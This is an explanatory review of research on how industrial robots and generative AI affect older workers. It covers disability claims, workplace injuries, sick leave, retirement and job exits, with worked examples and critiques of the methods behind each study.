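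The timing also suggests that jobs, more than health, explain the fall in disability applications. Between 2004 and 2007, robots lowered employment at ages 55 to 64, in line with the American job losses of earlier years, and the effect turned positive only after 2010. From 2004 to 2013, applications rose slightly more in places with more robots, and the entire fall came later. If robots had been reducing physical strain since 2004, we might expect some drop in applications before 2013. Slow filing is unlikely to explain the delay, since half of applicants apply within about eight months of becoming disabled. But physical wear builds up over many years, so robots may prevent disabilities that would have appeared only a decade later.

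Applications could also have fallen after 2013 because car towns were recovering from the industry's slump. Car making took 81 percent of new American industrial robots in these years and accounts for most of the variation in the study. Altindag and colleagues allowed for the change in each area's share of jobs in car making and, separately, for different trends in areas with more and less car making in 1970. The estimate stayed at almost 9 per 100,000 both times. They also found no sign that applications in these areas were already falling before 2004. These checks make a simple car boom a less likely explanation, though a recovery can bring longer hours and better pay without changing the industry's share of jobs.

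The researchers repeated the test using the share of local jobs that were routine in 2005 instead of robots. Applications fell more in areas with more routine work, again most of all among people aged 55 to 64. The researchers regard this as independent confirmation, but it adds little support for the health explanation because routine jobs include much office work, where automation removes no heavy lifting.

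These results are compatible with Di Giacomo and Lerch's finding that some workers who left employment because of robots went onto disability benefits. If 10 people in an area lose their jobs to robots and apply for benefits, while 18 others who would have applied do not, total applications still fall by 8, though the people who gain are different from those who lost their jobs.

### Injuries at work

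Injury records are more direct evidence about health. A study by Hyejin Kim (2026), cited by Altindag and colleagues, found that exposure to robots in South Korea lowered the number of workers' compensation claims per insured worker, with the largest falls in cases of permanent disability. Injured workers there receive compensation almost automatically, so the number of claims depends much more on how many people get hurt than on who decides to file.

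*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses injury reports from US employers in hazardous industries between 2005 and 2011. An increase of 1.34 robots per thousand workers lowered injuries by 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16 percent. The same increase lowered injuries by 28 percent in manufacturing but made no clear difference in shops, transport and services, which use few robots. Robots actually increased by only 0.37 per thousand workers over those years, which implies a fall in injuries of about 5 percent.

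Injuries that kept people off work did not fall. The whole decline was in injuries after which people kept working, often on lighter duties or in a different job. Gihleb and colleagues point out that employers may record days off inaccurately, but a separate survey of employers shows the same pattern. In *Automation and Diverging Health Risks*, Ang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used that survey's data for 33 states from 1996 to 2010. They found that 10 percent more robots lowered non-fatal injuries by 0.9 percent, with no clear change in injuries that led to time off. Injuries bad enough to keep someone at home seem the most likely to end in a disability claim, so this evidence gives only limited support to the idea that SSDI applications fell because injuries did.

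An injury rate can also fall without any job becoming safer. Suppose a plant has 50 press operators, whose injury rate is 12 a year per 100 workers, and 50 other workers, whose rate is 4. The plant's overall rate is 8. If robots replace 25 of the press operators, the overall rate falls to 6.7, even though the remaining jobs are as dangerous as before. The 25 former operators no longer risk being injured by the press, but they need new jobs.

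Gihleb and colleagues' German results are less open to this objection because the study follows the same people over time. It covers 6,228 workers between 1994 and 2016 and measures their exposure to robots by their industry in 1994. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the chance of having a disability by 0.3 percentage points, from an average of 6.4 percent, and the chance of having a physically very demanding job by 0.8 points, from an average of 21 percent. The effects are modest, but disability and physically demanding work both fell, as the health explanation predicts.

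Gunadi and Ryu (2021), in *Does the rise of robotic technology make people healthier?*, report a much larger effect in American cities. A 10 percent increase in robots per thousand workers was associated with a drop of about 10 percent in the share of low-skilled people in poor health. Altindag and colleagues add that the same study found less work disability and fewer people leaving jobs for health reasons. The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to believe, since it implies that doubling the number of robots would halve the share of low-skilled people in poor health. Physical tasks fell by only 1.5 percent for each 10 percent increase in robots. Gunadi and Ryu think lighter work explains part of the improvement, but the rest is unexplained.

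In *Robot Adoption and Occupational Health*, Filomena and Principe (2025) found that robots reduced fatal and non-fatal accidents in Italy between 2008 and 2018, particularly among men. They used robot adoption in Japan and South Korea as an instrument, so their result does not depend on the European robot data behind most American estimates. They suggest that firms moved workers to lighter, less dangerous tasks.

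The safety benefit of robots may depend on why a firm buys them. Marco De Simone and colleagues studied 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that 10 percent more robots led to about 2 percent fewer injuries, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2025). But their Social Europe article, *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*, limits the gain to high-tech industries. They found no improvement in low-tech industries, where firms automate mainly to cut costs and where many of the accidents happen.

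### Are older workers among those who benefit?

Most of these health studies give no separate results for older workers, but Ang and colleagues do. In American areas with more robots, hospital admissions fell overall, mostly among the young. People over 45 tended to do worse, with more admissions for conditions such as alcohol and drug abuse. Hospital records do not show where patients worked or whether they had lost a job, so the harm may have come from unemployment rather than from working with robots.

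Ang and colleagues also estimate that a 10 percent increase in robots raised the rate of fatal injuries at work by 1.3 percent, with especially large effects at ages 45 to 54 and over 64. They estimate that between 1996 and 2010, robots caused 42 extra deaths a year while preventing about 33,000 non-fatal injuries.

Robots are unlikely to have caused so many deaths. A review that Ang and colleagues cite found only 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Deaths involving machinery, which would include many robot accidents, did not clearly rise. The increase came partly from vehicles and from a category that includes hand tools and ladders. Robots might cause such accidents indirectly, by changing the work around them, but a comparison of 33 states could also reflect other changes in dangerous work. In the Italian results, by contrast, fatal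 accidents fell.

### Longer sick leave in Norway

The best evidence on people who work alongside robots is less favourable than the regional studies. In *Sick of Robots*, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025) used customs records to date Norwegian manufacturers' first robot imports, and linked the records to doctors' certificates for each employee from 2003 to 2018. They compared workers at these firms with those at firms that bought a robot at least five years later.

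Over the four years after the robot arrived, workers took an average of 1.7 more days of sick leave a year, on top of about 11 before. The effect varied widely by job:

- Office workers showed no clear change.
- Blue-collar workers took 2.7 more days, mainly because of muscle and joint problems.
- Blue-collar workers in routine jobs took almost 5 more days, about half of them for muscle and joint problems.
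- Engineers and technicians lost more days to injuries, probably because some of them install and repair the robots.

Most industrial robots stand in cages, so few production workers come near them. Umblijs and Østbakken suggest that robots harm workers further down the line by making their tasks faster and more repetitive. Workers were not clearly more likely to take leave for muscle and joint problems, but they stayed away longer. The effect was about half as large at firms that bought their first robot after 2008, perhaps because newer robots are safer or because firms have learned to use them better.

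Sick leave can rise while injuries fall. Gihleb and colleagues' American data cover injuries and sudden illnesses, whereas Norwegian doctors can also certify sick leave for a shoulder that has worsened over several years. Norway also pays employees their full wage for up to a year of illness. Without such cover, a worker with the same strain might keep working in pain and not be recorded as absent. The Rockwool Foundation's *Industrial robots cause fewer occupational injuries, but more stress in the workplace* (2024) reports similarly mixed effects in Denmark.

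Part of the Norwegian increase in sick leave may come from robots helping less healthy people keep working. The main estimates cover only people who stayed at the same firm, and Umblijs and Østbakken found that less healthy workers were more likely to stay after robots arrived. For example, a 58-year-old with a worsening back might leave without the robot and drop out of the data, but stay with it and take ten days of sick leave a year, which adds to the average. Comparing people with their own past removes lasting differences in health, but not the effect of this change in who stays. Robots could then raise sick leave while lowering disability claims. However, the less healthy may also have stayed because other firms would not hire them. The study does not report results by age.

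Chinese evidence shows a similar split between whole areas and factory workers. Liu and colleagues (2025; abstract reproduced in Healthcare Economist, 2025) found that one more robot per thousand workers in a Chinese city lowered residents' chance of having a chronic disease by 8.67 percent. By contrast, *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that manufacturing workers in regions with more robots reported worse health and were slightly more likely to have a chronic condition. A city's average health can improve even if its factory workers' health worsens, because many residents do not work in factories.

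### Deaths from drugs and alcohol

The gravest harm in the American data is overdose deaths, not accidents. Rourke O'Brien and colleagues (2022) found that these deaths rose in areas with more robots. According to Ang and colleagues, the increase affected people aged 45 to 54, among whom suicides also rose.

Gihleb and colleagues found much the same for drugs and alcohol, but not for suicide. In their American data for 2005 to 2011, an increase of 1.34 robots per thousand workers raised deaths from drug and alcohol abuse by 10.5 percent, and people reported about half a day more of poor mental health a month. These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who had never worked in a factory.

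Job loss is a more likely cause of the harm than the robots themselves. An earlier version of O'Brien's research covers 1993 to 2007, when robots were reducing local employment. Gihleb and colleagues cite research linking car plant closures to opioid deaths. They found no clear effect of robots on workers' life satisfaction or the mental strain of their jobs in Germany, where industry used more robots than in the United States but robots did not cause large job losses.

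## Do people work longer when the job demands less of the body?

Robots change staffing and the pace of work as well as physical strain, so their overall effect on employment or disability claims does not isolate the effect of lighter work. A more direct approach is to compare the retirement ages of people in physically heavy and light jobs, regardless of why the jobs differ.

### Retirement from heavy and light jobs

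*Nonmonetary Job Characteristics and Employment Transitions at Older Ages* (Angrisani, Kapteyn and Meijer, 2015) compares retirement among workers in more and less physically demanding jobs, using the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years. Of the full-time workers in the data, 12 percent had retired by the next interview. Workers whose occupation was one standard deviation more physically demanding, by O*NET's scores, were 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to retire, with age, education, health, pay and pensions held constant. Workers in poor health were 5.6 percentage points more likely to retire.

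A small difference like this adds up over time. If 12 percent of the remaining workers retire every two years, 53 out of 100 have not retired after ten years, compared with 48 if 13.5 percent retire every two years.

*The Role of Physical, Cognitive, and Interpersonal Occupational Requirements and Working Conditions* (Lopez Garcia, Mullen and Wenger, 2022) found a much larger difference in the same survey. It scored the physical demands of the most important job each person held in the prime of their career, instead of their current job. People whose earlier job required one standard deviation more lifting, stooping and similar activity were 10 percentage points more likely to be retired, and about 5 points more likely to retire between one interview and the next. They were also 5 points more likely to have a health problem that limited their work. The link between heavy work and leaving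 the labour force was strongest among men and people with less education.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. By their fifties, some people with bad backs have already moved to lighter jobs or stopped working, which narrows the gap between those still in heavy jobs and those in light ones. Comparing people by the job they held at 35 avoids this problem, but the gap then reflects decades of wear and the schooling that led to the job. A lifting machine introduced when a worker is 58 cannot undo thirty years of lifting, so the smaller estimate is probably a better guide to its effect.

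Even the smaller estimate may reflect more than physical strain. Angrisani and colleagues averaged the O*NET scores over broad groups of occupations, as few as nine in some years, so a high score also reflects other things blue-collar jobs have in common. When they used workers' own reports of physical effort, heavier work made a move to part-time hours more likely but had no clear effect on retirement, although an effect of about one point is within the margin of error.

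*The Implication of Physically Demanding and Hazardous Work on Retirement Timing* (Stengård, Virtanen and colleagues, 2022) followed 5,201 workers in Sweden aged 61 and over between 2008 and 2018. According to a summary by Lopez Garcia, Mullen and Wenger, physically demanding tasks and surroundings led to more retirement among blue-collar workers.

Robots so far seem to have lengthened few careers by making work lighter. In the German data from Gihleb and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered the chance of having a physically very demanding job by 0.8 percentage points. Even if leaving such a job cut the chance of retiring within two years by 5 percentage points, that would mean only 4 fewer retirements per 10,000 workers. This calculation leaves out any benefit from robots making a job somewhat lighter while it remains very demanding.

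### Healthier people hold the lighter jobs

People in light jobs tend to have better health, more schooling and higher pay than people in heavy ones, and all three affect when they retire. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore overstates how much longer people would work if their heavy jobs became lighter. In the invented example below, a light job raises the chance of still working at 65 by 10 percentage points, whatever the person's health.

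| | Heavy jobs | Light jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people still working at 65 | 40% | 50% |
| Unhealthy people still working at 65 | 15% | 25% |
| Share of people who are healthy | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone still working at 65 | 27.5% | 45% |

The raw gap is 17.5 points. The job accounts for 10 of those points when people of equal health are compared, and the other 7.5 arise because people in light jobs are more likely to be healthy.

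Comparing people of equal health can understate the effect of heavy work, because heavy work causes some of the bad health. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people in the heavy jobs are unhealthy only because of the work. If all 100 had spent their careers in light jobs, 60 would be healthy and 40 would still be working at 65, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. In this example, the true effect of a career in lighter work lies between the raw gap and the gap after allowing for health. Angrisani and colleagues allowed for health, so their estimate may leave out part of the harm that heavy work does. They also warn that traits they could not measure may lead people both to choose certain occupations and to retire early.

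### What a change in the pension age can reveal

Changes in the pension age help researchers avoid part of the selection problem. The government sets the new rules by date of birth, so they apply to people regardless of health or education. Researchers can compare how much employment rises in heavy and light jobs when the pension age goes up.

Suppose a country raises its pension age from 60 to 62. Among 61-year-olds, employment rises from 30 to 45 percent in heavy jobs and from 40 to 65 percent in light ones, increases of 15 and 25 points. Comparing the increases removes the initial 10-point gap, which could reflect health or schooling. The smaller increase in heavy jobs suggests that some of those workers could not keep working, but it doesn't prove this, because employers may also have been less willing to keep them.

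Angrisani and colleagues cite Norwegian research by Blekesaune and Solem, which found that people in physically demanding jobs often left work on a disability pension, while people with little control over their work left through early retirement schemes. Closing an early retirement scheme might therefore keep the second group in work but have less effect on the first group, who could still leave on a disability pension.

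The study of Finland's unemployment tunnel made a similar comparison, but by risk of automation instead of physical demands. Its simulation suggests that many people in high-risk jobs could work longer. Some of those jobs are clerical, however, so the result does not show whether a roofer or a warehouse worker could.

A trial that gave lifting aids to randomly chosen workplaces would isolate the effect of physical strain better than a pension reform can, because workers with and without the aids would on average have the same health, schooling and pension rights. Researchers could then record who still worked there several years later.

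### What older people say would keep them at work

Surveys can also avoid the selection problem by asking the same person about different jobs. *The effects of job characteristics on retirement* (Hudomiet, Hurd and colleagues, 2020) used Americans' own estimates of how likely they would be to work at age 70 under given conditions. Flexible hours were the most consistent influence. By the study's estimates, 32 percent of current workers would still be working at 70 if all of them had flexible hours, compared with 17 percent if none did. Physical demands, stress, mental demands, commuting time and the chance to work from home also affected people's expectations.

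Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, measured how much pay workers would give up for better conditions. They offered each worker a series of choices between two imaginary jobs, varying the pay and two other features at random. If β is how much a feature adds to a job's appeal, and δ is how much the logarithm of pay adds, the share of pay that a worker would give up for the feature is

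1 − e^(−β/δ)

For example, if β is 0.6 and δ is 4, the worker would accept a pay cut of about 14 percent. The features vary at random, so the estimates do not depend on who holds which job in real life. But the estimates only show which of two jobs a person would choose, and someone may prefer a lighter job without intending to stay in it any longer.

Light work alone does not keep people from retiring. *Older Americans Would Work Longer if Jobs Were Flexible* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey of 2,772 clients of the investment company Vanguard, aged 55 or over. Most had worked in jobs that required little physical strength, often in management. Half of those who had retired from their main job had left it by age 60.

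About 40 percent of the older people who were not working would have returned to work on the terms of their last job, and about 60 percent would have returned if they could choose their hours. One in five would have accepted an hourly pay cut of more than 20 percent to choose their hours. Only 28 percent of those who had retired from their main job had been able to change their hours there. Ameriks and colleagues conclude that a shortage of acceptable jobs keeps many older people out of work, probably because employers find part-time schedules unprofitable.

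These clients were wealthier, healthier and better educated than most older Americans, so they could afford to turn down a job with fixed hours. A construction worker with little savings may have to take any job he can physically do, and less lifting could matter more to him than a choice of hours. The survey includes too few such workers to test this.

### An index of age-friendly jobs

In *The Rise of Age-Friendly Jobs*, Acemoglu, Mühlbach and Scott (2022) built an index of how well each American occupation suits older workers. They started with nine features, including physical demands, pace, flexible hours, autonomy and paid time off. They weighted these by how much pay older people in the survey by Maestas and colleagues would give up for them, and by how much that amount differed between people aged 62 and over and people aged 25 to 34. Avoiding heavy physical work received a high weight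 on both counts.

A language model then converted O*NET's descriptions of each occupation, and the definitions of the nine features, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. An occupation's score is the similarity between its list and the weighted list for age-friendliness:

score = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₚdₚ

Here x is the occupation's list, d is the list for age-friendliness, and p is the number of entries in each. The researchers scaled both lists so that the score falls between −1 and 1. If the lists had only two entries and d were (0.6, 0.8), an occupation at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 and one at (1, 0) would score 0.6, so the first would be more age-friendly.

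In 2020, concrete workers and carpenters were at the bottom of the ranking, while receptionists, proofreaders and insurance sales staff were near the top. When 210 people ranked a selection of occupations, their average ranking correlated closely with the index (0.83). The survey included business students and college graduates recruited online, so it tests the index against common opinion more than against the experience of older manual workers.

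By this measure, about three-quarters of occupations became more age-friendly between 1990 and 2020, and the average score rose by 8 percent. Employment in occupations with above-average scores grew by 49 million. That exceeds the 41.5 million growth in total employment because many occupations moved above the average as their scores rose.

The 1990 figures are uncertain, however. The O*NET data that Acemoglu and colleagues used begin in 2002, so they estimated the 1990 ratings by extending later trends backwards. Changes within occupations account for 92 percent of the rise in the index, and all of those changes depend on the estimated ratings. The 1990 ranking also puts refuse collectors and baggage porters among the ten most age-friendly occupations, which is hard to reconcile with the high weight the index gives to avoiding physical work.

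### Who got the age-friendly jobs

People over 50 accounted for about two-thirds of the rise in American employment between 1990 and 2020, but less than half of the rise in the most age-friendly quarter of occupations. The table shows the share of each group working in those occupations.

| | 1990 | 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with degrees, aged 50–74 | 23.0% | 56.2% | +33.2 |
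| Men with degrees, aged 50–74 | 30.7% | 50.5% | +19.8 |
| Women without degrees, aged 50–74 | 33.6% | 49.0% | +15.4 |
| Men without degrees, aged 50–74 | 20.3% | 25.9% | +5.6 |
| Women with degrees, aged 15–49 | 25.7% | 52.2% | +26.5 |
| Men without degrees, aged 15–49 | 17.8% | 26.0% | +8.2 |

Older men without degrees gained least, although they have the heaviest jobs and the worst health of these older groups. In 2020 their occupations scored more than twice as high for physical ability as those of older men with degrees. They were also no more likely than younger men without degrees to have an age-friendly job, so they had not moved into easier work as they aged.

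Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Younger women and graduates also like flexible, light work and compete for the same jobs. Employers may prefer graduates because they expect them to be more productive. Older men often stay in manufacturing or construction, where they have worked for many years. *Barriers and Facilitators of Older Workers' Abilities to Obtain and Maintain Employment*, a review of earlier research, likewise concludes that limited schooling makes it hard for people in arduous jobs to move to lighter ones.

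Yet men without degrees accounted for 7.6 million of the 27.5 million increase in employment among older Americans, more than any other group by sex and education. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to the men's higher participation in the labour force and the size of their generation. So few of the men had moved into age-friendly occupations that these jobs are unlikely to be the main reason they worked longer. Their occupations may have become somewhat lighter without reaching the top quarter, but financial need or changes in pensions could also have kept them at work.

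The index has no separate results for Black and Hispanic workers, but in the rankings by Cole and colleagues, older Black and Hispanic men were still in the top quarter for physical work in 2019. Much of the racial difference may come from education. Maestas and colleagues found that 28 percent of workers without a college degree had jobs with intense physical activity, compared with 6 percent of graduates. Non-white workers were more likely than white workers to have physically demanding jobs, but that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for education, age and sex. The white group included Hispanic people who identified as white, so the result is weak evidence about Hispanic workers. If education is the main barrier, machines that lighten construction and factory work would help older Black and Hispanic men more than new office jobs they are unlikely to get.

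### When pace and stress replace lifting

A machine that removes the lifting from a job may also set the pace of work or leave the worker with fewer decisions. Netspar's research plan on technology and retirement cites Nikolova and colleagues (2024) on how robots can reduce autonomy, variety and the sense that work is meaningful, which could lead people to retire earlier. Norwegian factory workers took longer sick leave after robots arrived, which also fits a change from heavy tasks to faster, more repetitive ones.

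Losing autonomy could in principle cancel the benefit of lighter work. In the American study of people's prime-age jobs, one standard deviation more autonomy and flexibility went with a 22-point lower chance of being retired, about twice the difference for one standard deviation less physical activity. Taken literally, a machine that made work one standard deviation lighter but reduced autonomy and flexibility by half a standard deviation would leave retirement almost unchanged.

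That calculation probably overstates the loss for a warehouse worker. The link between autonomy and later retirement comes mostly from college graduates, while the link with physical strain is strongest among men and less educated workers. Autonomy also tends to come with interesting, well-paid professional work, which gives people other reasons to stay. *Importance of the Working Environment for Early Retirement*, which followed older workers through official registers, found a similar pattern. Heavy work, too little time to finish tasks and little influence over the job all predicted early retirement, but poor psychological and social conditions mattered more for people who sat at work than for those in physically demanding jobs.

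Stress seems to affect plans to retire more than actual retirement. *The relationship between workplace psychosocial environment and retirement intentions and actual retirement*, a systematic review, covers nine analyses of job demands such as workload and time pressure, only one of which linked them to retiring earlier. One of six analyses linked stress and pressure to retiring earlier, while three of five linked them to an intention to retire early. People under stress may want to leave but be unable to afford it. Counting significant results can also miss a modest effect if many of the studies are small. In the larger American sample that Angrisani and colleagues used, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported difficulty and stress raised the chance of retiring within two years by about one percentage point, slightly less than the effect they found for physical demands.

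Conflict between work and home life can also shorten careers, and less lifting does little to relieve it. In *Work-Life Balance and Labor Force Attachment at Older Ages* (2020), American workers aged 51 to 79 who reported more of this conflict were more likely to cut back their work later. In an earlier version by Angrisani, Casanova and Meijer (2017), women whose spouse became ill were more likely to go from full-time to part-time work, or from part-time work to retirement, if their jobs interfered more with life at home. These women may need different hours more than a lighter job.

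## Is generative AI changing which age group is at risk?

Desk jobs let many people work into their late sixties, because they put little strain on the body and often pay well. Generative AI can now do parts of many of these jobs. In American data since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen most among people in their early twenties. Weaker evidence suggests that people aged 55 and over in these jobs have also become more likely to end up out of work.

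### How researchers score exposure and complementarity

An AI exposure score rates how much of a job AI could do. Pizzinelli and Tavares use a score devised by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who compared ten uses of AI, such as recognising images and understanding text, with 52 human abilities. In simplified form, an occupation's score is

exposure = Σ w_k e_k / Σ w_k

where e_k is how far AI overlaps with ability k, and w_k is the importance of that ability to the job in O*NET. Suppose the overlap is 0.9 for reading and 0.1 for strength. A job that gives reading an importance of 5 and strength an importance of 1 scores 0.77. A job that gives reading 2 and strength 5 scores 0.33.

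This score does not show whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive, so Pizzinelli and Tavares add a second score for complementarity, the degree to which AI raises the value of a worker's labour instead of replacing it. It covers six aspects of a job: contact with the public, responsibility for errors, the danger if something goes wrong, the physical setting, how often the worker makes independent decisions, and the training required. They reason that customers and society will want a person in charge where these matter most. Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have almost the same exposure, for example, but legal assistants score lowest for complementarity because they do more routine work and make fewer decisions with serious consequences.

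Pizzinelli and Tavares split occupations at the median scores for exposure to AI and complementarity with it. They expect people in high-exposure jobs to gain from AI if complementarity is high and to lose if it is low. They expect low-exposure jobs to change little.

### Older workers hold more of the jobs that AI may help

Between 2010 and 2019, American men aged 55 and over were more likely than younger men with the same level of education to have jobs with high exposure and high complementarity. The same was true of women. People tend to move into such jobs as their careers advance, especially if they have a degree.

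The age gap is smaller when we ignore education, because younger people are more educated. In 2023, 57 percent of women aged 25 to 34 had a college degree, compared with 47 percent of those aged 55 to 69. Suppose that 60 percent of older graduates and 50 percent of younger graduates have these promising jobs, as do 25 percent of older non-graduates and 20 percent of younger non-graduates. Given the 2023 graduation rates, the overall shares would be 41 percent for older women and 37 percent for younger women.

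For men aged 55 to 69, jobs with high exposure and high complementarity pay better than other jobs and more often allow work from home. They are also less physically demanding than jobs with low exposure. But they are the most stressful of the three groups, so growth in these jobs might not persuade everyone to retire later.

The complementarity score depends on a judgement about which tasks people will refuse to leave to a machine, and it predates today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These are mostly software tasks, and the models succeed about half the time. In March 2025 the limit was about one hour. A lawyer may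 still have to sign each contract, but if an agent can draft and check it, a firm may need fewer lawyers to handle the same number of contracts.

Casas and Román (2024) studied people aged 50 to 66 in 24 European countries between 2004 and 2016, before generative AI, and found that those in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to retire early. The link was clear only among graduates. Few of these people can have used AI much at work, and the exposure score is based on what AI might do in future. The result therefore probably reflects the comfort of graduate jobs more than the effects of AI.

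### Older Americans in exposed jobs lost most of their advantage

In *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, Sanzenbacher (2026) tested whether this pattern changed after ChatGPT's release. He used 102,097 observations from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to see whether employees aged 55 and over were still working a year after an earlier interview. The earlier interviews took place between January 2014 and April 2025, but he left out people whose follow-up fell during the worst of the pandemic or whose year between interviews included the release.

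His exposure score runs from 0 to 100 and combines three measures: the tasks that language models could do in less than half the usual time, the tasks that suit machine learning more generally, and the abilities that AI can imitate. Web designers score 100 and orderlies score 4. Workers near retirement have about the same average exposure as those in mid-career. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, and LinkedIn used a different measure. They found that nearly half of older workers have jobs insulated from generative AI, compared with 42.2 percent of younger workers, according to the Star-Telegram.

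Sanzenbacher estimated how exposure affected the chance of having stopped work, and how that effect changed after ChatGPT. He controlled for age, race, education, earnings, part-time work and other characteristics. Before ChatGPT, an extra 18 points of exposure (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of having stopped work a year later by 0.55 percentage points. Afterwards, that reduction shrank by 0.50 percentage points, to almost zero.

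The table shows what his model predicts for older workers in six jobs, from the least exposed to the most.

| | Stopped work within a year, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
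| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

Exposed jobs still have the lowest exit rates, but the gap with other jobs has narrowed. Of 100 older programmers, 63 would still be working after five years at the old yearly exit rate and 56 at the new one, assuming each rate stayed constant and nobody returned to work.

These figures are predictions from a formula, not counts of people who left each job. The model scales a single estimate by each occupation's exposure score, so it would predict a rise for programmers even if all the extra exits had been among accountants. The predictions also include only the change linked to exposure, not anything that affected all jobs alike.

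Painters score low because the index mainly measures what software can do. AI-controlled robots that could paint walls or lift patients would make such jobs more exposed. For now, generative AI is little threat to older people in heavy jobs, but it also does little to relieve the physical strain that ends many of their careers.

Sanzenbacher concludes that the extra exits led to unemployment rather than to people leaving the labour force. The evidence that unemployment rose is better than the evidence that labour force exits did not. An extra 18 points of exposure raised the chance of being unemployed by 0.28 percentage points, which is statistically significant. The estimate for leaving the labour force is also 0.28 points, but it is less precise and could be zero. The estimate for people who called themselves retired is only 0.02 points. This pattern looks more like layoffs than voluntary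 retirement, although a rise in retirement of up to about 0.4 points is within the margin of error.

The study does not establish that AI caused the change. Sanzenbacher notes that cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard, while a boom in AI start-ups may be hiding some of the damage. He compared only two periods, so his results do not show when exits began to rise. The pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates also came between most of the earlier interviews and the later ones. Everyone in an occupation has the same exposure score, so trouble in a few large occupations could account for much of the result.

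### The youngest workers in exposed jobs lost the most

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the American company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

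Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, on how people use Claude for the tasks of each occupation. They count having Claude do a task as automation and getting its help to do the task oneself as complementary use. The first row of the table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The other rows give the change in employment linked to a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use, based on usage data released in March 2025.

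| | Aged 22–25 | Aged 26–30 | Aged 41–49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed jobs compared with least exposed (percentage points) | −17.9 | −4.8 | +3.1 | −0.9 |
| More use for automation | −9.8% | −3.6% | −0.8% | −0.6% |
| More complementary use | +1.6% | +1.0% | +2.4% | +1.5% |
| More use overall | −2.9% | 0.0% | −2.0% | −3.7% |

Automation is linked to large losses for the youngest workers and to almost none for people over 50. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, but worse at what people learn through practice. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, while a 58-year-old has plenty of both. In occupations where few workers have degrees, people up to age 30 also fared worse in exposed jobs, so experience may protect non-graduates less.

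The benefit for older workers is less certain than the harm to young ones. Complementary use is linked to an employment gain of about 1.5 percent for people aged 50 and over, but in the same analysis their employment was 3.7 percent lower where people used Claude more overall. In the later usage data, the gain remains, but the estimate of the loss is too imprecise to be informative.

Even the job losses among the young may have causes other than AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 to 9 percentage points. Education could be a separate cause, since the pandemic disrupted schooling, but it could also be part of how AI affects employment, if AI replaces what people learn in college. Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic and then declined relative to others. That boom had reversed by November 2022, and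 the gap has kept growing since, so a return to normal cannot explain all of it.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the youngest workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by about 13 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2 points in a large national survey, where the true figure could be zero. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors present their results as early warnings and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

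Most researchers have found little effect on total employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that employment in exposed American occupations was roughly flat overall but fell about 8 percent among workers under 30. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed in the Current Population Survey, but fell relative to the numbers of young people in other jobs and of older workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer young people after ChatGPT's release, though part of the decline may have begun earlier. Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in exposed sectors.

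### How AI could harm both age groups

Payroll records show no clear job losses among workers over 50, while the household survey shows more of those in exposed jobs out of work. The two results are compatible, partly because the expected effect on older workers is small. In Sanzenbacher's data, the most exposed fifth of workers score at least 40 points higher for exposure than the least exposed fifth. He estimates that this difference adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of having stopped work a year later, or roughly 4 points over three and a half years. The payroll estimate for people over 50 is a fall of 0.9 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7 to a rise of about 5, so it doesn't rule out a 4-point fall.

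The payroll data also show that people of all ages have been leaving their employers less often since 2022. These departures include moves to another firm, so they can fall even when more people stop working. Suppose that in a normal year 12 of 100 older workers change employers and 8 stop working. If jobs become scarce, 7 might change employers and 10 might stop working. Total departures would then fall from 20 to 17.

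A slowdown in hiring could harm both age groups even without more layoffs, because young people need a first job and older people who lose a job need a new one. Suppose that 6 of 100 older accountants lose their jobs each year and 4 find another by the next interview, leaving 2 out of work. If firms hire less and only 3 find another job, 3 are out of work. Exits would then rise on Sanzenbacher's measure, even though no more people had lost their jobs.

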